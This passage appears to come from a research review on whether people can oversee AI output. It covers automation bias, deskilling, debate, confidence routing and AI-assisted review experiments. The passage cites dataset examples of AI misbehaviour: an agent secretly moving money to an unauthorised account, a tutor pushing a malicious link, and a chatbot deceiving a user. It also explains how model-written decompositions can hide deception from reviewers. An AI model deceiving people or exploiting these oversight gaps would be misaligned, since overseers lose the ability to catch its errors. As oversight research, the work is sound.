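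Experiments with planted errors provide stronger evidence that bad advice itself does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which some physicians received a language model's advice with deliberate errors and others received it without them. Those who received the errors diagnosed less accurately, although everyone in the trial had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model. In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

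The harm can be small when the AI seldom fails. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected an earlier mistake in 9.1% of cases and lost a correct diagnosis in 0.6%. The AI was wrong in only 120 cases, and in 12 of these (10%) a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The rate must be higher among cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, because pathologists cannot have been right at first in all 120.

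### When the AI alone outscores physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

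The technology site TechCrunch objected that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, according to Park Jeong-min (2026) in the Korean news outlet iNews24. The study also used simulated cases, so it did not establish patient outcomes (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

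The comparison was between physicians and the AI and did not include physicians working with the AI, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors a physician would catch or how many of its correct diagnoses a physician would overrule. Still, if both scores applied to the same hard cases, opportunity would be at most 17%, because the AI was wrong no more often than that, and override risk would be 47 percentage points larger. For the team to beat the AI, a physician with the final say would have to be at least 3.8 times as likely to overrule it in the opportunity cases as in the override-risk cases. Specialists might manage this more easily because they would score higher on their own.

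### Remedies and what they cost

An obvious remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions under these arrangements than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the most effective arrangements the lowest ratings.

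*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They also seemed less willing to use the tool in their daily work, with an average rating of 3.2 compared with 4.2 for the others, although the groups were too small to rule out chance.

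Recording a first reading did not measurably lengthen the work in that study, but some participants complained that the AI made them spend extra time on certain findings. The larger drawback is that a person who reaches an independent verdict on every case does all the work they would have done without help, whereas MASAI's radiologists did 44% less. In alignment research, reaching an independent verdict could mean repeating much of an agent's analysis before reading its conclusion.

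Judging first also offers only partial protection. Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded an answer before seeing the model's. Physicians were right when the model was wrong 48 times, and they gave up their correct answer in 17 of them.

Skitka tested other remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, in which the aid again gave six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did having a second person share responsibility for watching the screen. Telling people they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 of the six. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

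This difference makes sense because an instruction gives people something specific to check. When a machine flags nothing, people have to keep checking everything to prevent omission errors. The same is true when a model reviews another model's work and reports no problems.

### The prediction for reviewers who see a verdict

Advice made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A good model is right most of the time, so its users usually improve on average, although the radiologists in Agarwal's study did not. The research therefore predicts that showing reviewers a model's verdict before they decide will make them more accurate on average but less likely to catch the model's errors.

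## How skills fade, or never form, when a machine does the work

Most of the doctors in the previous section's experiments had learned to judge scans and symptoms unaided, and they used that knowledge to catch the machine's errors. Regular use of the machine might cause people to lose this knowledge, or keep beginners from gaining it. Researchers can't detect either effect by comparing people's work with and without help on a single day, so they test what people can do after the machine is taken away.

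### Three effects that look alike

Someone who does badly without a machine after working with it may have lost a skill (deskilling), or may never have learned it because the machine did the work they would have learned it from. They may also still have the skill but be trying less hard, because help is there or they have got used to it. A lost skill needs practice, a missing one needs teaching, and someone who is trying less hard only needs a reason to try.

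| Effect | Whom to test | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a practised skill | Experienced people before and after long use of the machine, and similar people who never used it | Unaided work gets worse with time away from practice and recovers with practice |
| Never acquiring a skill | Beginners who learn with or without the machine, at random | Those who learned with it do worse when both groups work unaided |
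| Trying less hard | Anyone who has help, expects it or has just lost it | People skip or rush more work within minutes, and stop doing so when the result matters to them |

Companies' own records of AI use don't let them tell these effects apart. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what any of them could do without the tool, while experiments measure this only on a small scale. If a researcher's output doubled while their ability to check it declined, the records would show only the increase in output.

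### Pilots who could still steer

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly often, but mostly with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to steer, yet without these aids the group strayed off course on only one of 48 course assignments during arrival.

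The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing. They could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

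The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the alerts. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and 12 followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

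Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show directly that they had got worse. They all reported thorough early training in radio navigation, so they probably had learned it. They also reported no recent practice in it, but most sometimes flew with the autopilot off, so practice may explain part of the contrast between steering and navigating. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose the skill unless they follow along while the computer navigates. But wandering thoughts could also have caused errors during the test itself.

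Reviewing research consists almost entirely of keeping track of what a study has established, noticing odd results and working out their causes, which are the kinds of task the pilots did badly.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate fell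 from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most, which can happen by chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

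A further doubt comes from the examinations with AI, where the detection rate was 25.3%. This was also below the earlier 28.4%, although the same system had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the decline is real, reduced effort explains it better than lack of practice. The doctors are unlikely to have been out of practice, because the AI was on some days and off others, so they still did almost half of their examinations unaided, and each had done more than 2,000 before the study. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it.

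Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. He also co-wrote the main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The Norwegian figures are for examinations that found any growth of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes can be compared with those in the Polish study.

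| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians' detection of growths did not measurably change. Their odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval reaches 0.89, so both studies may be consistent with a small decline.

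The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but Pedersen and colleagues could not show that the doctors kept any of this gain. About a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, and beginners would normally hope to improve in that time. The study had no group that trained without the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI held them back. Three of the seven doctors also did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

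### Programmers learning a new library

Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence about beginners. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

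The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, though the paper's text gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to do it. The AI did not make its users significantly faster, since some spent several minutes composing questions.

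Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
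| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been more eager to learn. Still, people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions learned far more than those who only had it write the code, though the two groups did almost the same thing.

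The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasts. The assistant only answered questions in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which don't require them to think about what to ask.

### Giving up sooner

Some of the drop in performance after using AI happens too quickly for a skill to have faded. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants did three easy fraction problems alone and then 11 harder ones, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Those with GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems.

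People who had used the AI solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more, but this difference could have been due to chance. In a smaller experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. These gaps were much wider partly because the researchers had screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group.

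Most of the losses came from the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like those who never had AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, although the groups had done equally well on the easy problems at the start.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Those who had used AI skipped more problems, which suggests that they tried less hard, but those without AI had also just practiced on 11 problems. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so the results may have little bearing on a researcher who cares about the outcome.

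Newer studies also find that the effects of AI help depend on how people use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they had to work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite team contests that forbid AI. The paper suggests that people who qualify tend to be those who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

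### Chess computers as training partners

Machines can also build skill. Gaessler and Piezunka compared chess players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who mostly could not until 1989. Access raised ratings by about 11 Elo points. The gain is small, but it is an average across all players in the region, including those who never owned a chess computer.

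Other results also suggest that practice against the machines caused the gain. Early chess computers were better opponents when they played black, and players improved more with white. Only players weaker than the computers of their time benefited, and those with few tournaments nearby benefited most. The players' one weakness was in exploiting human blunders, which machines seldom make (see the section on chess).

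These players had to find every move themselves, and they learned what was wrong with it from the machine's replies. A coding agent normally does the work for the user. Researchers could instead use the same model to set problems for them to solve, so whether they learn from it will depend largely on how they use it.

### Where reviewers of alignment research come from

Researchers learn to judge experiments largely by running them. Someone who has spent a week on a surprisingly good result, and then found that test questions had leaked into the training data, will look for the same fault in other people's work. Lessons like this come from writing code, tracing crashes and repeating failed runs, the jobs junior researchers usually start with. These jobs are well specified and easy to check, so agents take them over first.

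Some of this had already happened at Anthropic by August 2025. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The most common daily use of Claude was debugging, reported by 55% of respondents and also the skill in which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. Employees described losing knowledge they used to pick up by accident. When they debugged a hard problem themselves, they read documents and code unrelated to it, and so learned how the whole system worked.

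The company calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Senior staff said they could check Claude's work because they had learned to program the hard way. One noticed that junior colleagues now came to them with fewer questions.

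Others at the company were unconcerned. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but no longer needed those skills and expected to be able to recover them. Another doubted that programming would go back to the way it was. Two compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, which handle details such as a computer's memory automatically. One of them cared more about what the code made possible than about such details, but the other pointed out that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory handling because of those languages. That loss may matter little to programmers who seldom have to check how their tools manage memory, but a reviewer's job is to check what the agent did. The senior engineer who missed junior staff's questions also thought that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

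These are the impressions of volunteers who answered their employer under their own names. They are also a poor way to detect a decline in the ability to spot errors, because people don't know about the errors they miss.

### Practising without the machine

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do tasks by hand that they know Claude could do, to keep up their skills. Nobody has measured whether this works for them, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. In the flight simulation described in the section on aviation, ten minutes of manual control made people better at monitoring, but that experiment tested attention, not lasting skill. If the Polish endoscopists' decline was real, working without AI on many days did not prevent it.

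The kind of practice seems to matter. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. They recommend that pilots practice navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on computer-based simulators, and check more actively what the automation is doing. They doubt how far people can keep up this checking when a system seldom fails.

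Changing how the AI helps may be easier. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

Alignment researchers could practise as pilots do in a flight simulator, by diagnosing hidden faults in a set of studies without an agent's help. Model organisms would suit this well because their faults are known. The faults would have to vary, or researchers would learn only to recognise the familiar ones. Regular unaided tests would also reveal a decline in skill that does not show in output figures.

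### The prediction for the next generation of reviewers

The evidence that skills suffer is stronger for people who are still learning than for experts. The programmers learned less in a randomised experiment, while the two studies of experienced endoscopists had conflicting results. Most of today's senior alignment researchers learned to run experiments before agents could do it for them, so they can probably keep catching errors for some time.

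Suppose a group has ten reviewers who each catch 80% of serious errors. Every year two of them leave, and their replacements, who learned the work with agents, catch 60%. Even if no individual gets worse, the group's average falls only to 76% after one year, but after five it is 60% and the people who could have taught the newcomers have left.

Research on skill therefore predicts that the quality of human review will decline after a delay, and more among newcomers than among experienced researchers.

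## Language models that help people judge AI output

Since 2022, researchers have also tested directly whether a language model can help people judge AI output. They began with exam questions and moved on to code, fact-checking and detecting deceptive behaviour. Several of these experiments recorded how well people did when the model was right and when it was wrong, so we can compare their results with those from medicine.

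### The first experiments

Testing how well people can supervise a system that knows more than they do requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people supervise the model without expert help, and the experts then check the result.

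In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version, with test questions that had known answers in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to look at. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

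These teams outscored a machine that was better than the people in them. That is difficult when a team can only choose between a person's finished answer and the machine's, but these participants could also ask follow-up questions and check whether the assistant contradicted itself. The researchers also expected the assistant to know many facts but to be poor at combining them, which left people something to add. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task, and the results exclude one participant in each group who had outscored the assistant without help.

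Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested a critic on real work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code so that the researchers had known bugs to check for. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

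Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They often deleted one of its comments but seldom added one of their own, so they corrected its false alarms much more than its omissions. One would expect this from Skitka's experiments, in which training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Whether the team was better than CriticGPT alone depends on how much time a false alarm wastes.

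Debate between two AI systems has a mixed record. Shi and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that it helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the text of a story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions whose answers they didn't already know. A smaller rise on related topics could have been due to chance. AI judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). After debates about COVID-19, people with strong prior beliefs judged 70.1% of claims correctly, and language models playing such people judged 78.5% correctly.

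*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games in 2025. Debate worked best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw. But in every game, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

All these methods show a person the model's work on every item. An organisation can instead let the model judge the items it is confident about and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to users. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per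 sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

People judged the sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and the AI judged the others.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

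People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did, which raised the total by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the cut-off and measured the result on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

The method achieved much less on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items on expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. They removed one set of questions that the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered almost perfectly. They then used part of the rest to choose the cut-offs and tested the method on the remaining 952 items. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of them, people on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items, and the study was far too small to distinguish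 it from zero.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. Given the 19-point gap in accuracy, the AI must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. To match the AI's accuracy, a routing rule would therefore have to choose the person at a rate at least three times as high on items only the person got right as on items only the AI got right. The researchers' fitted rules avoided most of the risk of wrongly choosing the person by using the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of items.

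Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched. Their 3,957 items included deciding whether a household robot should refuse a request, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and whether an agent had behaved suspiciously while doing office work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters. Three raters judged each item unaided, another three judged it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the people's answer.

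Unaided, people were right on 62.5% of items and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. People were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while the reverse was true on 15.5% (the override risk). Perfect routing, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would therefore have scored 78.0%. The opportunity is large partly because the researchers rejected tasks that models already did well, including one in which a model detected hidden backdoors in code 95.8% of the time.

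Real routing rules achieved little of the possible gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-model pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better member of the pair. Some rules did help, such as choosing whichever of Sonnet and the unaided raters was more consistent. Across all test items, that rule scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have scored 79.1%.

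### Why routing found so few corrections

Routing needs a model's stated confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for this purpose. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella.

Researchers measure this by taking one right and one wrong answer at random and calculating how often the right one has the higher confidence. A useless measure scores 50%. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73%, Gemini 3 Flash's scored 68%, and the level of agreement among the human raters scored 64%. Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of GPT-5-mini's confidence on their deception tasks, and all scored about 50%. Rescaling can correct confidence that is always too high, but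 it can't add information about which answers are right.

Sonnet also sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times when a household robot received an unsafe request. A rule that kept Sonnet's answer whenever it was consistent therefore discarded 39 correct human refusals.

Even a good measure of the model's uncertainty would show only that a question is hard for the model, but routing also depends on whether people find it easier. On questions about different cultures where Sonnet's answers varied, people were right in 33 of the 50 disagreements in which one side was right. On reasoning puzzles, they were right in only 11 of 28. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, low confidence did identify sentences on which people were better, perhaps because they could search the web themselves when the AI's searches were inconclusive.

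Another approach is to route questions by type. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at recognising social manipulation, such as an AI tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for a language model, which used them to assign each new item to a person or the AI. On average, this routing did no better than people alone or the AI alone, apparently because the patterns from the first set of tasks did not carry over to the second.

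Rules that used more of the correct human answers also tended to replace more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

### People compared with a second model

If combining two judges is so difficult, a company might prefer to use two models, which are cheaper and faster than people. Shi and colleagues compared pairing Sonnet with Gemini to pairing it with a person. The two partners were almost equally accurate, with Gemini right on 64.9% of the test items and unaided people on 64.6%.

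| Partner for Sonnet | Partner's accuracy | Correlation with Sonnet's results | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 0.60 | 74.9% |
| People | 64.6% | 0.41 | 79.1% |

The correlation would be 1 if both judges were right and wrong on exactly the same items. People could have corrected Sonnet on 12.1% of items and Gemini on only 7.9%, because Gemini more often made the same mistakes as people did.

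In some of the deception tasks, a simulated trading agent had received insider tips and reported to its manager. Sonnet and Gemini both wrongly called honest reports deceptive more often than people did. Sonnet made this mistake on 31 reports that people judged correctly, while people made it on two that Sonnet judged correctly. For Gemini, the counts were 21 and three. However, both models caught four deceptive reports that people missed. Language models may share such weaknesses because they learn from much of the same text, but the study did not test the cause.

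A person can therefore be worth including even when a second model is just as accurate, provided that the person's judgement stays independent.

### Evidence without a verdict

People are more likely to judge independently if they see the model's evidence but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences that routing had assigned to people. They compared ten groups of raters, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows three of these groups, scored by individual judgement. The last figure for wrong verdicts follows from the others in its row.

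| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, and they did not reliably improve on average. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations could be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

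One group saw two versions of the AI's output that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a single round of debate. They did not follow wrong verdicts or benefit from right ones, and their overall score of 64.9% was no better than that of people without help. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other group's. Nobody had trained the model to argue for a given side, so this was a weak test of debate.

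Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following wrong verdicts. The warning that the AI could be mistaken, which every group with help received, did not stop them either. All forms of help also slowed the work.

In a larger follow-up, raters judged the difficult sentences with search results and quotations, and the researchers took a majority vote. This raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without any help scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, close to the 75.1% that individuals had scored with evidence in the follow-up. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

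Berger and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for giving participants no time to learn. These raters improved over several rounds, and routing still beat the AI alone, scoring 90.3%. But the kind of help that worked for beginners stopped being useful, so an organisation would have to keep testing its tools as its reviewers improve. Withholding the verdict also protects reviewers only while the evidence is fair, and a model trained to convince them could mislead them by choosing which quotations to show.

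### Showing several possible answers

A less drastic option is to show several of the model's candidate answers, in the hope that people will compare them instead of accepting the first. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers and a short explanation of each, on 122 items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's main answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance.

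So the candidates did no measurable harm in that experiment, although people still adopted one of them in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. The candidates could do little harm on these items because people got only a fifth of them right without help, and the second candidate was sometimes correct.

Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, so that they would not know which one Sonnet ranked highest. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

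Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, so the opportunity was 12.7% of all items. With the candidates in view, they were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, or only about 7% of all items. The other shares can be calculated from the published figures.

| Share of all items | People unaided | People shown candidates |
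|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (override risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Perfect routing | 78.0% | 72.4% |

People's accuracy fell by less than a point, but the best score that any combination of people and Sonnet could reach fell by more than five points. On a slightly different set of test items, perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini scored 74.9%. After seeing Sonnet's answers, people seem to have offered fewer corrections than a second model would.

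In one deception task, a chatbot told a user that an eating disorder was statistically less likely for "my demographic trend", which made sense only if it had assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Three others saw a list of candidate answers from Sonnet, which included both the correct answer and the wrong answer that the chatbot was telling the truth. Two of the three chose the wrong one.

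In that deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random. Either the explanation for Sonnet's preferred answer was more persuasive, or whatever had misled Sonnet misled them too.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a weaker assistant. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it produced the candidates. People's accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points, which lowered the overall figure by two points, so average accuracy on the other tasks rose slightly. But people also did worse on some tasks that needed no search. They rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for household robots when they worked alone, and 81.2% when they saw the candidates.

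### Splitting a task can remove the question

People might also help more if they judged only the parts of a task that are difficult for the model. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions and answer those it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked for some questions made up of separate facts, such as which politician took office in the same year as two other events. On 20 such items, the combined answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone.

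When the model split the tasks into questions, the answers to all 17 deception tasks in the test set were wrong. The majority answer from unaided people had been right on nine of them, and the AI alone had been right on 14. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so neither the people nor the model considered it.

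Similarly, it turned a transcript in which an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all of them and passed none to a person. Whether a conversation is suspicious depends on how its parts fit together and what they seem to be for, and each part can look harmless on its own. A review of an agent's research could fail in the same way if it consisted only of separate checks on the code, data and statistics, and nobody was assigned to consider whether the experiment supported its conclusion.

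Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the overall objective and explain how each part related to it. People then reviewed the final answer. The complete failure no longer occurred. On the transcripts of agents doing office work, people's accuracy rose from about 61% to 71.7%. This only matched the score that Gemini, the model that had done the splitting, achieved on its own.

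The new version created a different problem, because Gemini's confidence was usually high enough for it to fill in the answers. On the questions about cultures, it answered 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reading its conclusions in smaller pieces. Their accuracy over all items rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This is close to the result of showing people Sonnet's candidate answers.

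### Paid raters and short tasks

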